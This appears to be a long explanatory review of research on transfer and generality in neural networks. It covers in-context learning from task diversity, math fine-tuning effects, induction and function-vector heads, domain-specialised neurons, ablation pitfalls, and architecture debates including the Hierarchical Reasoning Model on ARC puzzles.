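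Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the network got better at retrieving a list of nouns from earlier in a text in all 12 comparisons, but improved stably on a test of grammar in only one. Earlier researchers had suggested that brackets teach a network something like grammar, because sentences also have nested parts. But brackets also require retrieval, since a network has to find the matching bracket, perhaps far back in the sequence, to close one correctly. Predicting a grid requires retrieval too, because the network has to look up the same cell in the previous grid.

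A fourth warm-up task, removing repeated symbols from a list, only required the network to detect whether a symbol had already appeared. It lowered the average score by 7.2 points, even though the network then trained on ordinary data for 20 times as many steps. The retrieval explanation is still tentative because it rests on only four tasks. If it is right, this is transfer through identical elements, which here are small processing steps. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) also reports that the benefits of abstract data last through later fine-tuning.

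### Learning from varied tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how in-context learning arises in a setting much simpler than language, where they could calculate the best possible predictions.

The researchers trained transformers on a fixed set of tasks, with fresh examples each time, and varied the number of tasks in the set. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each example had eight inputs, and the correct output was the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its hidden number, plus random noise. The transformer had to predict each output from its inputs and the examples before it, of which there were at most 15.

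A network could succeed in training by memorising the tasks and using whichever ones best fit the examples. It could also succeed by learning *ridge regression*, a standard method that estimates the hidden numbers directly. Suppose there is only one hidden number, which was always 1 or 3 in training but is 5 in a new task. The examples show that an input of 1 gives 5 and an input of 2 gives 10. For an input of 3, a network that memorised the training tasks would use 3 as the hidden number and predict 9. At the experiment's noise level, ridge regression would estimate the hidden number as 4.8 and predict 14.3, close to the correct answer of 15.

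With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, they moved towards ridge regression. Additional examples from the same tasks made the network more like the memoriser just below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but above it they made the network more like ridge regression, and so better at tasks it had never seen. This is surprising because the memoriser has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so the networks that generalised did slightly worse on the tasks they were being trained to do.

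The threshold roughly doubled each time the length of the hidden list doubled, while the number of possible tasks grew exponentially. The networks therefore didn't need to see most of the possible tasks to generalise. In this experiment, a smaller transformer began to generalise at only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, fewer than the larger one needed, perhaps because it had less capacity for memorising.

However, every new task was another regression problem of the same kind, so this was near transfer. Raventós and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to divide a large collection of text into tasks and count them, so the threshold can't be converted into an amount of text for a language model.

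Later work has found the same shift from memorising to generalising in other simple settings, such as predicting draws from urns (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025). *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) shows that the range of the training tasks matters as well as their number. Each hidden list can be treated as a direction in space. Transformers trained only on a narrow range of directions failed on tasks in nearly the opposite direction, but succeeded once the training tasks extended to about 120° from the centre of the range.

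Variety can also speed up training. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), networks first learned what the tasks had in common and then learned the differences much faster. But the ability to generalise may not last. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses documents generated from a set of topics and predicts that, with enough topics, in-context learning appears first and is later replaced by a solution specialised for the training topics. More topics make in-context learning last longer. If regression works the same way, the threshold found in 2023 may depend partly on when training stopped, although training the smaller network for four times as long didn't change it.

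### Does training in mathematics improve other abilities?

Developers often train pretrained language models further on mathematics or programming, because a program can check the answers. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate worked solutions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts each problem itself, and training makes its successful attempts more likely.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 models with such training. Many had improved at mathematics but not elsewhere, and those trained with reinforcement learning transferred better. Because the models also differed in other ways, the researchers then trained copies of a single model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on one set of mathematics problems. They trained one copy to imitate a larger model's detailed solutions, and another by reinforcement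 learning using only the final answers. Each figure in the table is the average of four tests.

| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitation | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper reports 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.) Imitation worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning for mathematics, but it more than halved the score on tasks such as conversation and following instructions. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites weights that older skills depend on.

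One planning test inflates the average gains in other reasoning. Scores on it rose from 10.7 to between 65 and 70 whichever method the researchers used, which suggests that the original model was failing for some simple reason, such as not answering in the expected format. Without that test, the average rises from 36.6 to 37.5 with imitation and to 46.2 with reinforcement learning, so only reinforcement learning produced much transfer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after imitation, partly because the model had learned how to present its answers, and then to 65% after reinforcement learning.

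Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning causes less forgetting because it changes the model less. It strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, whereas imitation pushes the model towards another model's style. When they asked for a resignation email, the model trained by imitation used many words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are more useful in mathematics. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by limiting how much imitation could change the model.

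Transfer from training on mathematics may not depend on the mathematical content. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another network rating the answers, improved mathematics and programming almost as much as reinforcement learning on mathematics did. If the content matters little, the training probably taught the models little new mathematics and mostly helped them use what they had learned in pretraining. Transfer from mathematics to open-ended requests was weaker, since improvement on those requests required the rating network. The models were fairly small and answered without long reasoning, so larger reasoning models could behave differently.

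An experiment with a stronger model supports the same conclusion. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 programming tasks improved Kimi K2.7 Code on six other benchmarks by 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The original model already had most of the relevant knowledge, and the researchers think it learned a better way of finishing work. But there was only one training run, and the 20-point gain was a rise from one to five solved tasks out of 20, which could easily be luck.

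Transfer between two domains can also depend on which one a model is trained on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured transfer among mathematics, programming, database queries and general reasoning by the minimum accuracy that could be guaranteed on new problems. Training in mathematics raised this minimum in all three other domains, by up to 25.9 points, but training on database queries lowered it in mathematics by 4 points.

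Some combinations do much more harm. According to *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, training on mathematics and logic puzzles improved both but cut programming performance by 22.56%. Adding programming to the mixture prevented the drop. *Gym-V* (2026) found that narrow training on visual tasks could teach a model a default strategy that worked in one domain but was wrong in another. Some of Gick and Holyoak's students made a similar mistake when they proposed spreading the rays out over time.

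### Data, scale and training method

No experiment has varied data, scale and training method together, so nobody can say what share of transfer comes from each. The formula from 2021 allows a rough comparison of data and scale. In the example with 40 million parameters and Python as the target, replacing half of the English with more closely related data, code in other programming languages, raises the effective data transferred from about 140 million to 550 million characters. Getting the same increase from size alone would take about 34 times as many parameters.

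Adding data without adding variety can be harmful, as it was below Raventós's threshold. Training method can matter as much as data or scale. With the same starting model and the same mathematics problems, training it to imitate solutions lowered its average on other tasks by about 25 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 7. That comparison used only one model and one source of solutions, so a gentler form of imitation could narrow the gap.

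In each of these comparisons, transfer changed substantially even though nobody added a component to make the network general. This suggests that much of a network's generality lies in what it learned from varied data. Training could still have produced a compact mechanism that many tasks share, but measuring transfer alone can't show whether it did.

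## Has a general-purpose mechanism been found inside trained networks?

Researchers have looked for general-purpose mechanisms in trained language models by disabling attention heads or neurons and checking which tasks the models then do worse at. The best candidates so far are two kinds of attention head that help a model learn from examples in its input. But most of the neurons they have tested seem to matter mainly in one domain.

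### Induction heads

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that most in-context learning comes from *induction heads*, which continue repeated patterns. If the word B followed the word A earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B the next time A appears.

The copying takes two attention heads in different layers. Suppose the text so far is "blick dax wug blick". The words are made up, so the model can't have memorised the sequence in pretraining.

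| Position | Word | Information the first head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | blick | none |
| 2 | dax | the previous word was "blick" |
| 3 | wug | the previous word was "dax" |
| 4 | blick | the previous word was "wug" |

The first head attends from each word to the one before it and adds that word's identity to the current position. The second head, in a later layer, is the induction head. At position 4, it compares the current word, "blick", with the added information and finds a match at position 2. It then copies the word at position 2, "dax", which raises the probability that "dax" comes next. If "dax" does come next, the same steps predict "wug".

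Olsson and her co-authors studied 34 transformers, measuring in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th word fragment of a text than the 50th. Most of this ability appeared in a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. Transformers with a single layer never went through this change, because one head can't build on another's output within a layer. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer could match a word's predecessor, single-layer models improved too. In small networks with attention heads but no ordinary neurons, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

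The researchers ran no ablations on their largest models and described their evidence for those models as correlational. But they found that induction heads in a model with 13 billion parameters could match similar patterns as well as identical ones. One head that copied random sequences also found the corresponding words when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped with lines such as "March fish: 0", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the same type. These hand-picked examples show what induction heads can do, but not how much of a large model's learning depends on them.

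### Function-vector heads

A second candidate came from experiments on short tasks, such as giving a word's opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, gave models prompts with several example pairs (hot and cold, tall and short) followed by a new word. To find the heads that carry information about the task, they did the following:

1. They ran the model on many prompts for one task and averaged each head's output at the last position.
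2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task.
3. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

They repeated this for every head and averaged the results over many tasks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they kept the ten of its 448 heads that had the largest effects. A task's *function vector* is the sum of these ten heads' average outputs for that task.

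They could then test whether the vector was sufficient by adding it to the model's internal activity when the prompt contained no useful examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six tasks, including antonyms, plurals and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
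| GPT-NeoX | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The researchers tested only words the model got right when given ten proper examples, so these figures measure how much of its normal performance the vector restores. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to complete a sentence about what a word usually means, it gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

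A function vector has much less effect when researchers add it in the late layers, which suggests that those layers find the antonym or the translation. The heads seem to identify the task that the examples demonstrate, and other parts of the network carry it out. The network uses the same few heads for many tasks, so they come closer to a dedicated component than anything in the studies of transfer.

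### Comparing the two by ablation

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They scored every head on both mechanisms and took the top 2% for each. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than at least 90% of all heads.

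This correlation makes ablation results harder to interpret. If researchers disable the 50 strongest induction heads, some of those will also be fairly strong function-vector heads, and the damage may come from losing that second role. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment but left the top heads of the other kind intact. They replaced each disabled head's output with its average across tasks and tested how well the model learned new tasks from ten examples.

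Disabling function-vector heads still reduced performance severely. Disabling induction heads reduced it hardly more than disabling random heads did, at least in models with over a billion parameters. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. Some of the effect attributed to induction heads in earlier ablations probably came from function-vector heads.

The result was different when Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson's measure, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th word fragments. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. This is close to a double dissociation between two abilities that researchers both call in-context learning. Induction heads help a model use a long text to predict what comes next, and function-vector heads help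 it work out a task from a few examples, so neither kind is the single mechanism of in-context learning.

The two kinds of head are also linked during training. In seven models with saved intermediate versions, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads and gradually lost that behaviour, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one. Researchers could test this by disabling induction heads throughout training and checking whether function-vector heads still form. Disabling induction heads in a finished model can't test it, because the function-vector heads have already formed.

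### How general are function-vector heads?

Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads using 26 tasks and tested their importance on 19 others. The heads were useful beyond the tasks used to identify them. But nearly all the tasks in this research are simple and have short answers, so the results are weak evidence about how a model learns a new kind of proof or a new programming library from its input.

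The heads may also depend on a question's format. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for the same concept in open-ended and multiple-choice questions and found that they had almost nothing in common. A largely separate set of heads represented the concept consistently in both formats, but these weren't the heads that drove performance. Todd et al. had found that function vectors still worked, though less reliably, in 20 other prompt formats. The two results are compatible because those formats differed mainly in punctuation and labels, a smaller change than switching from open-ended to multiple-choice questions.

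Researchers have also found other ways that models represent tasks. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes "lexical task heads" in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, most of which are not the function-vector heads that serve many tasks. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that transferable representations of a task appear only at some points in a text and cover only a limited part of its meaning. The researchers reproduced this with function vectors in Qwen3 models but couldn't get them to work in Gemma 3.

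The vectors themselves are specific to a task or family of tasks. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026), a vector taken from translation into one language also promoted correct translations into several others. Removing it made translation worse but left general performance intact. The heads are therefore a fairly general means of passing on specific instructions. The case for calling them a dedicated component would be stronger if models without them could not learn unfamiliar tasks in any domain but kept skills that need no examples, such as recalling that Paris is the capital of France.

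### Neurons that serve one domain

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, August 2026) examines whether a model's ordinary neurons, as opposed to its attention heads, specialise by domain. The study used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, none of which had modules built in. Its 46 tasks covered language (8, mostly grammar), formal reasoning (20, in arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). Each of these domains is associated with a different network in the human brain.

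Every task consisted of paired problems that differed in one detail, such as "132 − 129 =" (answer 3) and "130 − 129 =" (answer 1). The researchers scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the difference between the two answers, then took the top 0.1% for each task. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, and it was higher within domains in all six models. A computer program that sorted the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps nearly reproduced the four domains. Neurons for all four domains lay in the middle and late layers, but only language neurons were also common in the early ones.

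These percentages make the sharing look smaller than it is. In the smallest model, each task had a set of 1,311 neurons. At that model's average overlaps, two tasks in the same domain would share about 260 of them, and two tasks in different domains about 80. Two sets of that size drawn at random from all the model's neurons would share only one or two neurons on average, or about four if both were drawn from the same third of the network. The sets are therefore specialised by domain but still overlap substantially between domains. The shared neurons might do something general, or they might only help with something routine, such as formatting the answer.

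Han and colleagues then disabled the top neurons for one task and tested the model on another, for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
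| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average loss of 25.9 points is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 pairs within a domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss would be about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant.

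Disabling the formal-reasoning neurons lowered scores on physical and social reasoning by only about 3 points. Han and colleagues match formal reasoning to the multiple-demand network, which in people is active during difficult tasks of many kinds. If the models had a similar general component, and arithmetic and logic depended on it, disabling these neurons should also have seriously harmed physical and social reasoning. The small drop is evidence against a general component among the neurons that the method can detect.

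### The comparison with GPT-2

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, so the overlap might reflect vocabulary rather than reasoning. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. A model passes a pair of problems only if it prefers the right answer to both, so random guessing would pass 25% of pairs. GPT-2 passed 77% of the pairs in language, but only 3% in formal reasoning, 5% in physical reasoning and 9% in social reasoning. It usually preferred the same answer to both problems, so it was missing the detail that changed the right answer.

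Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to about 1.6 and was barely significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the separation between kinds of reasoning depends on a model being able to do the tasks. They seem to exaggerate when they call GPT-2's effect an order of magnitude weaker than any large model's, since by their own standardised measure it was 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in every large model.

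The comparison shows that the method doesn't find four groups in every network, but it is less convincing as a test of what causes them. If GPT-2 barely distinguishes the two problems in a pair, its neurons' scores may be mostly noise, which would produce little overlap whatever causes the grouping in larger models. GPT-2 is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models. It would be better to compare versions of one large model from before and after it learns to solve the problems.

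The researchers also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, which recovered the four domains much less accurately than grouping them by shared neurons. But this comparison controls only for the wording of the questions, not the answers. The method examines neurons just before the model answers, and some of these might only make numbers or words for feelings more likely. Arithmetic and code tasks often have numerical answers, so they could share such neurons even if the model solved them in different ways.

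### Why would specialisation emerge?

One explanation for specialised brain regions is that they save energy, because only a few neurons need to be active at a time. Language models aren't trained to save energy, and Han and colleagues think specialisation instead arises because of interference. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to reason about motives, clues and the path of a bullet at once, and these computations could corrupt one another if they used the same neurons. Learning one skill could also damage another, as in catastrophic forgetting. For example, changing a neuron's weights to improve arithmetic might damage its role in social reasoning.

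The explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. A simpler possibility is that the domains use different neurons because they need different computations. A neuron that detects when to carry a digit is useless for predicting how someone feels after losing a competition, so training wouldn't lead the network to use it for both, even if interference did no harm. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could train similar networks on mixtures of domains that interfere to different degrees and check whether more interference leads to more separation.

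### What the method can miss

For each neuron, the score is

(activity on the original problem − activity on the alternative problem) × gradient,

where the gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activity would change the model's preference for the correct answer. A neuron that is equally active on both problems therefore scores zero, however important it is.

Suppose neuron P distinguishes the two problems and neuron Q amplifies P's signal, so that the model's preference for the original answer is P × Q. This product should be positive for the original problem and negative for the alternative.

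| | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on the original problem | 1 | 5 |
| Activity on the alternative problem | −1 | 5 |
| Gradient on the original problem | 5 | 1 |
| Score | (1 − (−1)) × 5 = 10 | (5 − 5) × 1 = 0 |
| Preference after substituting the alternative activity | −5 | 5 |
| Preference after setting the neuron to zero | 0 | 0 |

The model needs both neurons, since setting either to zero reduces it to guessing, but only P gets a score. The main ablation also misses Q. Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with what it would have been on the alternative problem, rather than with zero, and this changes nothing for Q.

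Q stands for any machinery that a model uses in the same way for both problems in a pair, such as neurons that track the instructions or hold intermediate results steady. Domain-general machinery seems especially likely to be part of Q, because the paired problems differ in one small detail of content and otherwise require the same steps. The formula therefore implies that a general mechanism could be present in all six models and go undetected, though Han and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

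The researchers repeated the ablation in one model with two other methods, setting neurons to zero or to their average activity. Both methods would reveal Q's importance if Q were disabled. But the researchers still chose which neurons to disable by score, so they would rarely include a neuron like Q.

The analysis also leaves out attention heads, including the function-vector heads. It covers only the last position before the answer, although a model may do much of its computation while it processes the problem. The cut-off of 0.1% also favours specialised neurons. When the researchers took the top 5% instead, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance alone would produce an overlap of only about 2.6% at this cut-off. In the model they tested with the top 5%, disabling the neurons for one task reduced accuracy by 43 points on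 tasks in the same domain and by about 17 points on other tasks. The most influential neurons for each task are mostly specialised, but many lower-ranked neurons serve several domains.

### Localiser studies

Neuroscientists find specialised brain regions with a *localiser*, which compares activity during two tasks that differ in one mental demand. Fedorenko's comparison of easy and hard problems is an example. In 2025, Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues published work applying this method to language models. Han and colleagues report that AlKhamissi's team found a set of language units that models needed for language tasks, but got mixed results for reasoning.

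Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed this up in 16 models, five of which could also process images. They looked for social-reasoning units by comparing activity on ten stories about false beliefs with activity on ten about out-of-date photographs, and for the counterpart of the multiple-demand network by comparing activity on hard and easy sums. They then set the top 1% of units to zero and tested the models on established benchmarks. As controls, they disabled the 1% of units with the lowest activity, and random units.

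Disabling the top units did not harm performance on any of the six benchmarks significantly more than disabling the control units did. On one mathematics benchmark, disabling the *least* active units did the most harm. Disabling the arithmetic units also harmed social reasoning more than disabling the social units did.

The localiser is more likely to have missed the units that matter than to have found a general-purpose component. Such a component, if activated by hard sums, would explain the last result, but it should also matter for mathematics, where the arithmetic units were no more important than random ones. Ten stories of each kind are very few, and hard sums differ from easy ones in ways that have little to do with reasoning, such as having longer numbers. A localiser also selects units by activity alone, whereas Han's scores take account of whether a neuron's activity affects the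 answer. This may be why Han and colleagues found specialisation where Jamaa and colleagues did not. The two groups also looked at different parts of the network, since Jamaa's units belonged to the combined output of each layer, where one number can carry information from many neurons.

Better materials may help. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used four sets of localiser stories, with 100 items per condition, and report causal evidence for social-reasoning units. They also think that models use some of the same machinery to understand implied meanings, such as hints and irony, though they call the evidence for this suggestive. Across 48 models, accuracy on social reasoning correlated at 0.68 with accuracy on implied meaning, and predicted it better than general language ability did. Even if they are right, machinery shared by two such similar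 abilities would be only slightly general.

### A shared workspace

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a shared "workspace" in language models. The psychologist Bernard Baars used the same word in the 1980s for a part of the mind that makes information available to many specialised processes at once. A similar workspace in language models would not contradict Han's results, because specialised neurons could still exchange information through a common channel. All transformers have a simple channel of this kind. They keep a running list of numbers for each word fragment, and each layer takes its input from that list and adds its output to it. Han and colleagues scored individual neurons, not this list, so their method would not detect a workspace in it.

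A workspace would be general in the sense that every domain uses it, but it might do none of the reasoning itself. Damage to such a workspace could disrupt routine tasks as well as new ones. To count as a dedicated component for generality, a workspace would have to matter more for unfamiliar problems than for practised ones.

### Redundancy and compensation

Ablation can also miss a mechanism when several components do the same job. Suppose a model answers correctly if its preference for the right answer is above 2, and two heads each add 3 to that preference. Disabling either head leaves a preference of 3, so the model still succeeds and each head seems unnecessary. Disabling both reduces the preference to zero, and the model fails. Olsson and her co-authors warned that similar heads could hide one another's effects in this way, partly because transformers rescale their internal activity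 before producing an answer, which can make up for a lost contribution.

Some parts of a trained network become more active only when others fail. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how a small version of GPT-2 works out which of two people a sentence refers to. When they disabled the attention heads that normally copy the right name, other heads took over much of the copying. Thomas McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model and called it the *Hydra effect*. These networks compensated immediately, with no change to their weights, whereas a brain can recover by relearning over months.

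The measured damage also depends on the method of ablation. In the model where Han and colleagues compared three methods, disabling formal-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points when they replaced the neurons' activity with activity from the alternative problem, 8.0 points when they used the average activity, and 6.2 when they used zero. The first method does more harm because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. All three results show specialisation, but the largest exaggerates how badly the model would do if it only lost those neurons. Zeroing can exaggerate the damage too, by pushing the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so that later layers malfunction for reasons unrelated to what the neuron does.

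Disabling parts in groups gets around some of the redundancy, but researchers have to choose which groups to test. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million sets of three. Fakhar and Hilgetag could test many combinations because their network was tiny. In a large model, researchers usually group parts by a score such as Han's or by a type such as induction heads. They are therefore likely to find only the kinds of mechanism they already know how to measure.

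## Do machines need a part designed for generality?

Disabling parts of a trained network shows which parts that network relies on, but not whether every general system needs them, because a network trained without them might have learned to do the same tasks another way. To test whether a part is necessary, researchers have to build systems with and without it and compare them. Several prominent researchers think that current networks lack something generality requires, though they disagree about what it is.

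### Program search, world models and symbols

Chollet thinks that a neural network in effect fits a smooth curve to its training data, so it works well on inputs close to those data and badly on inputs far from them. He would add *program search*, in which a system tries many short programs on the available examples and keeps one that reproduces them. With 50 basic operations there are over 300 million five-step programs, so a network would have to suggest which to try first. In a 2024 interview he called large language models a dead end on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Afifi-Sabet reports in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* that he also said OpenAI had set back progress by five to ten years by drawing money away from other approaches. Results on his ARC puzzles seemed to support him. Language models had grown enormously since he published the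 puzzles in 2019, but the best score in early 2024 was only 33%.

That December, OpenAI's o3 model scored over 75%. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and suggested that o3 was searching for programs after all, in the form of written chains of reasoning. He may be right, but this interpretation makes his claim harder to test. If any network that solves new puzzles counts as searching for programs, then networks can learn program search and don't need a separate part for it.

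LeCun thinks the missing ingredient is a *world model*, which predicts how a situation will change if the system acts. A robot with a world model could imagine several ways of moving a full glass and choose one that doesn't spill the water. The design he published in 2022 has separate modules for perception, memory, prediction and goals, along with a *configurator*, a dedicated component in the sense used here, that sets up the others for the current task. LeCun speculated that people have a single world model in the prefrontal cortex, which they reconfigure for each task. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, also expect world models to help systems perform new tasks without training on them. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun still maintained in 2026 that language models weren't intelligent, because intelligence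 is shown by solving new problems without prior training.

The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that a general system needs symbols and operations that apply to any value of a variable. In the 1990s he trained small networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even numbers, which all end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1011, the networks tended to answer 1010. People shown the same examples usually infer that they should copy the whole number. Both answers fit the training data, so the networks made no logical mistake, but they had an inductive bias that people don't share. Marcus thinks the remedy is to build symbolic machinery into the system.

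### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, defended the opposite view in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that building human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had usually helped at first, but that these programs repeatedly lost to general methods that could use more computing power.

Sutton singled out two general methods, learning and search, so he disagrees with Chollet less than it might seem. He objects to building in what people have already discovered, but not to building in ways of discovering things. He doesn't think language models are enough either. In 2025 he criticised them for imitating what people write instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions.

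His examples also come from fields where more computation eventually improved results, and people still had to invent methods that could use it, such as the transformer. The history of AI is therefore a reason to be suspicious of elaborate designs, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular part is necessary.

### Changing only the architecture

A fairer test is to train two networks on the same data, with the same amount of computation and equally careful tuning, and change only the architecture. Even then, a difference in scores can mean two things. Suppose a network's error after using an amount of computation C is

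E + A × C^(−0.05).

A new part that lowers A by 5% is useful, but a network without it can catch up by using about 2.8 times as much computation. If the part lowers E, no amount of computation will let a network without it catch up. People who say that current networks lack a necessary ingredient are making a claim about E. Researchers can't tell from a comparison at one size whether a part lowers A or E, so they have to repeat the comparison at several sizes.

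In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures at many sizes. The best architecture at one size was often not the best at another. The ordinary transformer wasn't always the best, but it improved most consistently as networks grew. A year earlier, Sharan Narang and colleagues had found that most published modifications to the transformer brought little benefit when tested under the same conditions. Neither result rules out a better design, but both show that a promising result from a small network can be misleading.

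In-context learning doesn't require a transformer either. In 2023, Ivan Lee, Nan Jiang and Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick tested 13 architectures, including recurrent and convolutional networks, on simple artificial tasks. All of them could learn from examples in the input under some conditions. Jane Wang and colleagues had already trained a recurrent network to do something similar on Harlow's task in 2018.

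Differences do appear at larger sizes. In 2024 researchers at Nvidia compared a transformer with a *state-space model*, which compresses what it has read into a summary of fixed size instead of looking back at individual words. Both had about 8 billion parameters and trained on the same data. The state-space model matched the transformer on many tests, but it was worse at tasks that required copying from the input or learning from examples in it, such as finding a number in a made-up phone book. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

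Moonshot AI reported in 2025 that its Kimi Linear design, which replaces three of every four attention layers with an alternative that needs less computation, outperformed a full-attention model trained in the same way. In 2026 the Allen Institute for AI reported that its own hybrid needed less training data than its earlier transformer. The developers were testing their own designs, so independent tests would be more convincing. The results suggest that a network benefits from a precise way to look things up in its input, but that a few attention layers are enough. All the designs produced broad language models, and they seem to differ in how efficiently they learn.

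### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient, a company in Singapore, published an apparent counterexample to the bitter lesson. Their *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (HRM) had only 27 million parameters and reportedly scored 41% on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues attributed the result to HRM's brain-inspired design, which combines a slow planning module with a fast module for details.

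ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run these tests, took the system apart to see which components mattered. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how it works:

1. Before training, the developers rotate, flip and recolour each puzzle to make up to 1,000 variants.
2. The network receives a grid and a number that identifies the puzzle and the variant.
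3. The slow and fast modules take turns updating a shared internal state, then the network produces an answer.
4. The network decides whether to stop or to feed its result back in and refine it. This is the *outer loop*.
5. At test time, the system answers many variants of each puzzle, undoes the changes and takes a majority vote.

On 100 hidden puzzles, HRM scored 32%. ARC Prize judged the nine-point drop to be at the high end of normal variation, but not a sign that the system had merely been fitted to the public puzzles. With so few puzzles, a score of 32% is consistent with a true score anywhere from about 23% to 41%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set from 2025, HRM scored only 2%.

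ARC Prize then changed one component at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | within about 5 points of HRM |
| One round of refinement instead of none | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes through the outer loop instead of one | score doubled |
| Training without 560 additional puzzles | fell from 41% to 31% |
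| 300 variants of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | almost no change |

The brain-inspired hierarchy therefore mattered little. The comparison even favoured HRM, because HRM used more computation and nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. The two did equally well with a single pass through the outer loop.

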